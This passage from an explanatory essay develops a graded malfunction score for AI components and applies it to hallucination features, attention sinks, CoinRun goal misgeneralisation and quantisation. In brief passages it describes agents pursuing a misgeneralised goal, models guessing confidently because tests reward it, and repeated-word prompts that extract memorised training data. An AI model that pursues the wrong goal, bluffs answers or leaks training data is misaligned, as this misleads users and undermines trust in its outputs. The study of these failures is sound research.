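The module now provides half the benefit its maker promised. About 0.45 of the score is due to the changed surroundings, since the module's weights have not changed. This part is a contextual dysfunction, which the warehouse could fix by moving the lamps back. The other 0.05 was present on the first day. This split assumes that nothing else changed and that R and B are the same for both sets of pictures.

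Now suppose that the company installs the same module in a clothing warehouse, where it mistakes mannequins for people and overlooks workers behind the racks. It is right 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, so M is 0.52/0.42, or 1.24. An M above 1 means that a component does harm in the way it is being used, but its output can still contain useful information. Anybody who knew this module's record could reverse every answer and be right 60% of the time.

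M depends heavily on the baseline. With B at 0 instead of 0.50, the module in the badly lit warehouse would have an M of 0.21/0.92, or 0.23, which is less than half its previous score. A baseline of zero makes sense when guessing has almost no chance of success, such as when a system has to name one worker out of ten thousand. For a yes-or-no question, it counts successes that guessing would also have produced as the module's own. It also hides harm, because M can then never exceed 1. The module in the clothing warehouse would score 0.57, which would wrongly suggest that it was still doing some good.

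### Sampling error

If the 71% comes from a test on 400 pictures, another 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(P(1 − P)/n), where n is the number of test cases. Here it is 0.023, which gives P a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.75 and M an interval of about 0.39 to 0.61. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every test score, assuming the questions are a random sample from a much larger set.

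If the 90% on training-like pictures also comes from 400 cases, M for those pictures could be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, so the module may well perform as its maker promised in good light. The effect of the lamps is much clearer, since the two scores differ by 0.45, with an interval of about 0.33 to 0.58.

This way of computing intervals is unreliable on small tests. If a module gets 20 pictures out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though further testing could reveal mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that even with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. It recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1, so M could be as high as 0.19.

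The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related answers can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Suppose the 400 pictures show only 20 workers, with 20 pictures of each, and the correlation between results for the same worker is 0.3. The pictures then contain about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the interval for M widens to between 0.23 and 0.77.

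Pan and colleagues counted how often self-driving cars in California left self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019, adjusting for miles driven. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling, with a monthly slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. But the counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

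R and B may also be estimates. If B is estimated from a separate set of 400 test cases, the interval for the module's M of 0.50 hardly changes, because R and B are far apart. But if R were 0.92 and B were 0.90, a fall of one percentage point in P would raise M by 0.5, and 400 test cases would be too few to distinguish a perfect component from a useless one.

More test cases do not correct mistakes in the grading, and a wrong answer key adds to M even if the component worked correctly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One of their two tests simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, and the agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the other 26.

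### Choosing the reference level

In the worked example, R came from the maker's promise. Other standards give other scores for the same module:

| Source of the standard | R | M on training-like pictures | M after the lamps moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own level at the end of training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.48 |
| The maker's promise | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The best competing module | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
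| What the warehouse needs | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

In good light, whether the module has any fault depends on the standard chosen. The choice matters much less once the lamps have moved, because every standard in the table then gives a score of about a half. People who want to excuse a slightly weak component can often find a standard it meets, so they should have to choose R before they see P.

The first row uses the historical standard, X, which detects only changes, while the last row can also show that a component was poor from the start. Zhao argues that reliability depends on the user, because people can need different things from the same program. Zhao adds that the requirement for a part should follow from the needs of the whole system, including its safeguards. If a guard checks the picture whenever the module is unsure, the module itself may not need to reach 0.99.

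Setting R at 1 is a demanding choice. Some pictures are too dark or blurred for anyone to judge, so even the best possible module would have an M above 0. Under any of these standards, how high M must be before the word "dysfunctional" applies is a separate decision.

### Choosing the weights

M can change with the share of pictures taken in dark aisles, even when the module and the lamps stay the same. Suppose that moving the lamps left some aisles dark, and that the module is right 90% of the time in bright aisles and 52% in dark ones. If half of the pictures come from dark aisles, P is 0.71 and M is 0.50, as in the worked example. If a tenth do, P is 0.86 and M is 0.14. If eight-tenths do, M is 0.77.

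*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a real model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with nine out of ten questions of the first kind would see about 87% accuracy, while a user with the opposite mix would see 59%. The mixes in the study were illustrations, since nobody had measured how often users ask each kind of question.

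Most tests weight every task equally. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) objects that users encounter some tasks far more often than others, and recommends weights that match actual use, with separate figures for the tasks on which a model does worst. Reporting both is useful because weighting by frequency gives rare situations almost no effect on the average.

The number of faults is a poor substitute for a weighted average. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Repairing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

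Testers can still take extra samples from conditions where rare failures are likely, if they correct for this when they compute the results. Suppose dark aisles supply a tenth of the pictures in use, but a tester takes half of the test pictures there. Counting each dark picture 0.2 times and each bright one 1.8 times restores the true mix. Without this correction, the test is good for finding faults but overstates how often they matter.

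A situation on the list can also cover inputs that a model treats very differently. A calculator can ignore the spaces in a sum, but language models can be sensitive to such details. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the questions changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who tries one wording of each question may therefore get a misleading grade. Testers can avoid this by trying the wordings that users choose, in realistic proportions, but these proportions are often unknown.

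B also depends on the mix of situations. If only one picture in ten contained a person, a module that always answered "nobody" would be right 90% of the time, and a module with 92% accuracy would barely improve on that baseline. In such cases it is better to grade the pictures with and without people separately, or to give both groups equal weight.

### Removal and self-repair

Researchers can conveniently find B for a whole module by replacing the module with a coin flip. To find B for an attention head inside a network, they have to ablate the head, and other heads may then perform its function.

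Suppose a network is right 92% of the time when one of its heads works properly, and 71% when the head sends out wrong information. If researchers remove the head, a backup takes over and the network is right 85% of the time, so M is 0.21/0.07, or 3. If they remove the backup too, the network is right 50% of the time, and M is 0.21/0.42, or 0.50. The first value shows that the network would be much more accurate without the faulty head. The second shows how much of the head's job is still getting done, compared with having neither the head nor its backup. An engineer deciding whether to switch the head off needs the first value, while someone comparing how well different heads perform their functions needs the second.

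McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether to credit an output to the part that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that would produce it after damage. Researchers must decide this before they can define the component's absence and use M. If a model does better without a head, as in some of Rushing and Nanda's tests, B may rise above R. The formula then cannot be used because its scale has no meaning, and researchers may have been wrong about the head's function.

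How researchers remove a component matters even when it has no backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each removal method as a setting on a single scale. It identifies one or two neurons in each of four language models that carry much of the model's judgement about whether a statement is true. At +1 on the scale, these neurons have their normal activity. At 0, their activity no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at −1, they have the activity they would normally have for the opposite statement. Replacing a neuron's activity with zero or with its average puts it at a different point on the scale for each statement, and researchers who use these methods usually do not know which point.

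The suitable setting for M is 0, because the baseline is meant to be uninformative. A setting of −1 makes the neuron misleading. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, that setting reduced the right answer's lead, added up over a true and a false statement, from 7.78 to 3.67. A baseline of 3.67 would probably be too low, so a neuron that carried no information would seem to be partly working.

The baseline should also come from the same situations as P. Bad lighting may make the rest of a network worse as well, so a baseline measured in good light can make a useless head look harmful.

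### Several functions in one score

It is better to report M separately for each of a component's functions, even though M has no units and can be averaged over them. If the neuron for Colorado and tornadoes lost its tornado function, M would be 0 for Colorado and 1 for tornadoes. The average would be 0.05 if Colorado accounted for 95% of the neuron's use and the scores were weighted by use, but 0.50 with equal weights.

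The choice of weights does not always affect how models rank. *FDE-Bench* changed the weights of its four stages, and the seven models it had tested stayed in the same order. But even when the ranking is stable, the sum can be a poor description of an individual model.

Even within one function, a surplus in one place can cancel a shortfall in another. If the camera module were right 100% of the time in bright aisles and 84% of the time in dark ones, with equal weights, its average would be 0.92 and M would be 0. For the dark aisles alone, M would be 0.19, and the module's accuracy in bright aisles doesn't help the workers in dark ones.

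Scores for different components are also hard to combine, because the result depends on whether the components fail together. Suppose two modules each miss one person in ten, and an alarm sounds if either detects someone. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses one person in a hundred. If they are copies of the same network processing the same image, they miss the same people, so the pair still misses one in ten. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model often fail together, and advise against multiplying the reliabilities of parts unless there is evidence that the parts fail independently.

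### Severity stays separate

A left kidney that has stopped completely has an M of 1. Mr. Smith's heart has an M of only 0.67, with the average ejection fraction of 60% as the reference level and a stopped heart as the baseline, but its malfunction is far more harmful. M therefore measures only lost performance, and severity has to be measured separately.

In the 1970s, the computer scientist John Meyer was looking for a way to evaluate aircraft control computers that could drop their least important tasks when parts failed. Meyer (1992), in *Performability*, recalls that he first attached a value to each level of performance. In late 1976 he decided to separate the two, so that his measure described only what a system could accomplish and people could attach their own values to the results.

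Many safety measures combine frequency and severity. Rabanser and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues count a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, so an agent that commits minor violations in 20% of its tasks gets the same risk score, 0.05, as an agent that commits serious ones in 5%. If a minor violation is a badly worded email and a serious one is a deleted database, few companies would regard the two agents as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They point out that an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, which an average would hide.

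Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are disastrous, or safe but unreliable if it often fails without hurting anybody. One practical approach is to limit how often failures of each severity may occur. Zhao imagines a company that accepts an AI system for billing disputes only if it is 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. If conversations are independent, the company would need 119 in a row without a serious failure to be that confident. M could still be small or large, depending on how the system handled its ordinary work.

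### Average and consistent success

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

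If R is 1 and B is 0, an average of 97% gives an M of 0.03, and an average of 86% gives 0.14. The first value better fits a user who asks one question and checks the answer, and the second better fits a company that runs the same task unattended every night.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the exam has a high share of difficult questions and these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The comparison between single and consistent success is still informative because it uses the same questions for both. Questions that tested visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an average over all subjects understates how well the models work for a user who never submits a picture.

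A less consistent component can sometimes serve a user better. Suppose the warehouse detector that misses a tenth of people at random and the one that misses everyone in a dark aisle each take four pictures of every person. The first looks less consistent, because it gets all four right for only 66% of people, compared with 90% for the second. But if one sighting is enough to stop a forklift, the first is far safer, because it misses one person in ten thousand while the second still misses one in ten.

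The score can reflect either need through the success grade. If the camera module has to be right about four pictures in a row, and its mistakes are independent, P falls from 0.71 to 0.25. The promised module and the coin have to meet the same stricter test, so R becomes 0.72 and B becomes 0.06. M rises from 0.50 to 0.71. If the mistakes are not independent, someone has to measure success on runs of four directly.

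### Graded measures in engineering

Engineers have long had ways to grade a part more finely than working or broken. Huseby (2025), in *Domination and multistate systems*, describes multi-state reliability theory, in which each part has a rank from 0, for complete failure, up to its best state. A rule called the structure function gives the state of the whole system from the ranks of its parts. For example, suppose the camera and the module can each be failed, usable or good, and the alarm system is only as good as the worse of them. If the camera is at least usable 95% of the time and the module 90%, and they fail independently, the system is at least usable 85.5% of the time.

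Unlike M, this theory shows which combinations of states are just enough for the whole system to reach a given level. Its ranks are less informative about size, because the step from failed to usable need not equal the step from usable to good. The theory usually assumes that improving a part never makes the system worse, but the two heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name violate this assumption.

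Meyer's measure, performability, is the probability that a system's performance over some period falls within a given range. In his example of a telephone exchange, performance is the share of calls that get through during a busy period. Two exchanges may both stay above the level that counts as failure even though one loses many more calls than the other. Meyer therefore calls a division into "up" and "down" "too coarse". Performability describes the whole spread of results, so it distinguishes cases that M treats as equal. Suppose one detector finds everyone on nine days and nobody on the tenth, while another misses a tenth of people at random. The chance of finding at least four people in five on a given day is 90% for the first detector and, on a busy day, close to 100% for the second. However, performability has no built-in reference level or baseline, so it does not show how far a poor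 result falls short of what the component is for.

Fuzzy set theory offers another kind of degree by letting a thing belong partly to a set. A heart with an ejection fraction of 35%, for example, might belong to the set of dysfunctional hearts to degree 0.6. This degree describes how well the word "dysfunctional" fits, whereas M describes how much performance is missing. Membership could also be calculated from M. It could be 0 up to an M of 0.1, 1 from an M of 0.4, and rise evenly in between, so a component with an M of 0.25 would be dysfunctional to degree 0.5. This makes the change from weak performance to dysfunction gradual, but somebody still has to choose where it starts and ends.

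The recent measure most similar to M is Rabanser and colleagues' measure of robustness, which is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. This equals 1 − M if the reference level is the agent's normal accuracy and the baseline is zero. The camera module would score 0.71/0.90, or 0.79, so its M would be 0.21, compared with 0.48 when the baseline is a coin flip. A zero baseline suits many of the researchers' tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, because they are hard to complete by luck. Across 15 models, most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but some did much worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

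Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of tries that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds and also if it always fails. A detector that finds each person in a random 90% of pictures scores 0.64, while one that never detects anybody in the dark aisle scores 1. The researchers intend this, since they want to measure reliability independently of ability, but a user has to read the score together with the success rate to avoid mistaking constant failure for good performance. They also found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, even though accuracy had risen.

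Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure, assuming that each task starts in a fresh session. Small shortfalls in the success rate add up over many tasks. If a component ought to succeed 99% of the time but succeeds 98% of the time, with a baseline of 0.50, M is only 0.02, but its chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure is 36% instead of 61%. The estimate depends on what one believed before testing, so the researchers repeat the calculation for a range of starting beliefs and report the range of results. That range can be wide when there are few test cases. The same treatment would suit M when R or B is disputed.

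## The measure applied to known failures

Researchers who want to explain a failure often measure a component's performance but not its reference level or baseline, so even a well-documented failure may have no malfunction score, M.

### A familiar name

Language models sometimes invent facts, or hallucinate. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism that normally prevents this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used 30 million features to build a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, and traced which features contributed to an answer. They then strengthened or weakened those features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

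Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology instead of an answer. The difference seems to come from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress these features, and the model answers "Basketball".

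The mechanism failed when the team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several features that had responded to Jordan were active again, though more weakly. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

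These features worked if their function is to detect familiar names, because Karpathy's name is familiar, but they gave a false alarm if their function is to detect questions that the model can answer. Fagerberg and Garson's theory favours the first description. The second better explains why these features would come to switch off an apology during training, since switching it off is useful only when the model has an answer.

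Both functions may be real and come from different stages of training. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes patterns of activity for known and unknown names in a base model, which has had only pre-training. The same patterns affected whether the chat version refused to answer, so fine-tuning apparently gave an existing mechanism a new function.

Lindsey and colleagues do not report how often the features misfire, so M cannot be calculated from their results. They examined a few chosen prompts, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To calculate M, testers could ask 1,000 questions about familiar people, half of which the model can answer. Suppose the features suppress the apology for 95% of the answerable questions and correctly allow it for 70% of the others, so P is 0.825. Without the features, the model would always apologise,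 which is right half the time, so B is 0.50. If the developers wanted 95% on both kinds of question, M would be 0.125/0.45, or 0.28.

That baseline assumes that the apology is the default and no other part can suppress it. Some of the team's results suggest a more complicated mechanism. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have any effect.

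### A marker for the first word

An attention head has to distribute all of its attention, even when no earlier word is relevant. Many models handle this by giving a lot of attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares the first token to a bias, a fixed term that does not depend on the text. Heads collect unusually little information from it, so it can take up spare attention with little effect on the output.

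For this to work, the model has to identify the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced how Meta's Llama 2 does this. Attention heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the one they are processing. But a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself, and this leaves a recognisable mark. One or two neurons in a later layer respond to the mark by making the token's internal activity very large, which attracts attention in the layers above.

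A long run of one word triggers the same neurons. If a text has ten other words followed by 990 copies of "poem", a head that spreads its attention evenly collects 99% of its input from the copies, so the result is almost the same as for "poem" on its own. The first layer therefore marks the copies as if each began the text, and the model drifts into unrelated writing. Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a single word as the run grows. It took about 450 copies to trigger the neurons in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a model from Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words, such as "dust", did not trigger them in Llama 2.

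If the function of this mechanism is to distinguish the first token from later ones, R is 1, the score of a perfect mechanism. First tokens are rare, so first and later tokens should get equal weight, which gives a signal stuck at "not first" the baseline score of 0.50. On ordinary text, the mechanism is presumably almost always right, so M is close to 0. In a long enough run of one repeated token, it is right about the first token and wrong about the copies, so P is 0.50 and M is 1. These scores are idealised, because Yona and colleagues measured the size of the activity, not an error rate. The activity grew as they added copies, so M would probably rise gradually from 0 to 1.

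If one text in 100,000 contained such a run, the average M over everyday use would be only 0.00001. The severity can still be high. Earlier researchers found that repeated words could make ChatGPT reveal text memorised from its training data.

The mechanism malfunctions on particular occasions because of a limit that every copy of the model shares. It has no defect in the sense of damage, because its weights have not changed since training ended. Nor is this a contextual dysfunction, because a strange prompt is a passing event and not a stable change in the surroundings. Yona and colleagues largely corrected the malfunction by holding the neuron, at every position after the first token, at its usual level for the second token. This stopped the false marking. In three models, scores on five general tests changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 points.

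### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and pits. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it and rewarded them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the coin was in a random place instead, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely prevented the misgeneralisation.

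Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and published figures that allow a score. An agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. An agent trained further with a method from the researchers' own company got it in 71.70%, after a person had chosen between two possible goals. With the best agent as the reference level and the crude program as the baseline,

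M = (0.717 − 0.591)/(0.717 − 0.555) = 0.126/0.162 ≈ 0.78.

If R is 1 instead, M is 0.92. But the crude program is a doubtful baseline, because it plays clumsily and also does not respond to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. A better baseline would be an equally skilled agent that could not see the coin. If that agent also got the coin 59% of the time, M would be 1 for any reference level above 59%, because seeing the coin made no difference. Langosco and colleagues calculated a baseline of this kind, and their trained agents missed the coin less often than it predicted, so M would be below 1 for those agents.

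It is less clear whether anything in the agent malfunctions. Its ability to run and dodge is almost intact. Training preserved the habit of running right because it led to the coin, so the habit's function is arguably to reach the coin. On this reading, the habit fails because the coin's position, which was fixed throughout training, has changed. This is a contextual dysfunction, like that of a zebra's stripes after biting flies have stopped avoiding them. If the habit's function is only its nearest effect, moving right, then nothing has failed. Shea's theory supports the first reading, since reaching the coin is the outcome that made the habit persist.

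The agent also has two learned components that failed in different ways. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses its estimates to adjust the actor, which chooses the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic failed to estimate the reward, and the actor also failed to do what the critic rated highest. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have waited at the wall and still missed the coin.

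More varied training can correct the behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to illustrate how a model can become misaligned by generalising incorrectly from its training data.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied similar failures in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training kept producing mice that ran to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another form of training, a program favoured levels with high regret, which is the best possible result on a level minus the agent's result. Regret is the numerator of M when R is the best possible result. Levels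 with the cheese elsewhere had high regret for a mouse that ran to the corner, so the program chose them more often. The mice then learned to find the cheese even if only 1% of the levels originally had it elsewhere. But in a harder game with keys and chests, the program estimated the best possible result poorly, and one version of the method did worse than ordinary training.

Some new situations have no reference level. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, or first one shape and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes new to every agent. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. But if neither object was ever a goal, neither choice is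 a success or a failure, and M cannot be calculated. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, so an agent that returns to its first goal succeeds by the first stage's standard and fails by the second's.

### Compressed weights

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers to save memory. A 4-bit number, for example, can take only 16 values. Any lasting loss from rounding the weights is a defect, and the original model provides a clear reference level.

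*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured this in ten heads of Pythia-410M that retrieve names from earlier in a sentence, using deliberately poor compression settings. At 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead fell by 1.70, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the model compensated. The intact model's lead was about 4.4, so if the baseline is a lead of zero, M for the model's performance on this task is about 0.12. Without the compensation, it would have been 0.39. M for the heads must be higher than 0.12 if they supplied less than the whole lead, but computing it would require their total contribution before compression.

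Larger models compensated less. When the team removed heads that contributed 0.5 to the lead, the rest of Pythia-410M made up for all of it, but in Pythia-12B, which is about thirty times larger, 0.38 of the loss remained. Component damage that is obvious in a large model can therefore be invisible in a small one.

How serious the damage looks also depends on which function one tests. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, reduced the numbers that pass between layers to 4 bits. People usually judge such compression by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. With well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%. Guesses at such questions are almost never right, so the baseline is about zero and M equals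 the relative fall in accuracy, 0.10 to 0.23. For questions about a short passage given to the model, M was at most 0.06. The results were much the same when they compressed the weights as well.

Perplexity can make the same damage look negligible. In one version of the model Qwen3-4B, perplexity rose by 10% from 7.90, so the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, rose from 2.07 to 2.16. A model that gave 100,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.5. With that baseline, M is about 0.01, but on one set of factual questions it was 0.23. A baseline that used word frequencies would narrow the gap between these values, though probably not close it. The lost facts were mostly rare ones. Each model lost a fact six to eight times as often when none of the other three models could recall it as when all three could.

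Some losses seem to differ in kind as well as in degree. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and to 2 bits and tested its recall of facts. At 4 bits the model was still usable, and when it answered wrongly, the right answer was typically among its five most probable tokens. At 2 bits its accuracy was zero, and the right answer ranked in the thousands. More than 30% of the signals that control the neurons had changed sign, and the most active neurons were mostly the wrong ones.

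With a baseline of zero, the 2-bit model has an M of 1. M does not show whether the damage is repairable. Zhou and colleagues recovered many of the right answers in the 4-bit model by copying activity from the original model into its early layers, but doing the same in the 2-bit model had no effect. M also depends on how near misses are graded. If only the top answer counts, a right answer that has dropped to second place scores zero, even though the model still has most of the information needed to produce it.

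*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found no drastic changes under mild compression (4 or 8 bits), and the number of neurons that never activate stayed about the same. This is compatible with the loss of rare facts, because a neuron can remain active while becoming less accurate.

### Where the standards disagree

| Failure | What training selected | What the maker promised | What a user needs |
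|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar name leads to an invented paper | A failure if the features are for detecting known answers, but not if they are for detecting familiar names | A failure if the maker promised that the model would admit ignorance | A failure for a student looking for a reference, but not for a novelist |
| A repeated word triggers the marker | No lasting fault, since it works as well as it did in training | No promise about the marker, though the model may break a promise to follow simple instructions | A failure only for someone who needs very long repetitions |
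| The agent runs past the coin | A contextual dysfunction if the function is reaching the coin, but no failure if it is moving right | A failure if the promise covers coins anywhere, but not if it covers only levels like those in training | A failure for anyone who wants the coin |
| Compression removes facts | A defect, since performance is below its earlier level | Depends on the loss that the promise allows | A failure for someone who asks about rare facts, but perhaps not for someone who summarises documents |

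The standards agree most closely about compression, where the model has changed and the earlier version is available for comparison. But a supplier might promise only that perplexity will stay within 15% of the original. The compressed Qwen model would fall within that limit even though it lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers on one set of questions.

In the other three cases, the selection-based standard is hard to apply because people can describe the selected effect in several ways. A standard based on promises avoids this difficulty but rarely covers small parts, and one based on need changes with the user. If someone needs an agent that gets the moved coin in 90% of levels, the corrected agent used as the reference level for the coin experiment has an M of 0.183/0.345, or 0.53. Langosco and colleagues, however, had set up the training to show that an agent could learn the wrong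 goal, so they needed an agent that ran past the coin.

### Are invented answers malfunctions?

Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) says that language models' fabrications "are not pathologies or malfunctions" but direct consequences of how people designed the models. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, by the philosophers Slater, Humphries and Hicks, also rejects the word "hallucination" as misleading and potentially damaging. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) notes that chatbots are prone to factual mistakes because they work by detecting probabilistic patterns in their training data. On this view, the same process produces true and false answers in the same way.

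Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that supports part of this view. They imagine using a language model to sort statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. A model that sorts badly must be giving too much probability to false statements, so it will also produce them. They prove that

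error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being well calibrated. Pre-training tends to keep δ small. For somebody's birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about 0.005. If a model sorts 10% of such statements wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of its answers about birthdays will be false.

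This holds even if every statement in the training text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. "Pickleball" is similar. The name of a sport was a probable continuation, so the model succeeded by the standard that Williams assigns to pre-training.

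Kalai and colleagues think invented answers are avoidable after further training. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent one. They blame the persistence of invented answers largely on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way. If developers release whichever model scores best, they may be unintentionally selecting for guessing. The argument shows that guessing can raise scores on such tests, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from them.

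"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty strongly affects M. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. Another gives the same 60 answers but guesses at the other 40, getting 2 right and 38 wrong. Without a penalty, the guesser scores 0.62 and the honest model 0.60, so if the guesser sets the reference level, the honest model falls short of it.

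With t at 0.5, each wrong answer loses one point and the guesser's score falls to 0.24. If the honest model is now the reference level and the baseline is a model that always says "I don't know", the guesser's M is 0.36/0.60, or 0.60. With t at 0.9, each wrong answer loses nine points, the guesser's score is −2.80, and its M is about 5.7, which makes it far worse than a model that never answers. Rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1 would not change M, because M is a ratio of differences between scores.

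The right reference level also depends on why the model is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate tries. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one D. Since a better model can count the letters, it is reasonable to expect the right answer. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, the most one can expect is "I don't know".

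The critics are right that a false answer need not mean anything has broken, but a consequence of design can still be a malfunction. If a manufacturer designs a printer with a roller that is too small, the paper jams are a consequence of the design, and the printers still fail to do what buyers were promised. Calling this a design fault doesn't excuse anyone, because it blames the designers. This also partly answers the worry about responsibility in the title of the Scientific American essay.

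The critics' argument is also weaker for models that have had further training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a mechanism that normally stops it from inventing answers, and the mechanism failed at that function on the question about Karpathy.

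## Reporting malfunction in degrees

Companies must already report some malfunctions to regulators, and engineers must design against them. The rules often grade the possible harm in detail, but treat malfunction as something that either happens or does not.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or sort emergency calls. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

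- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
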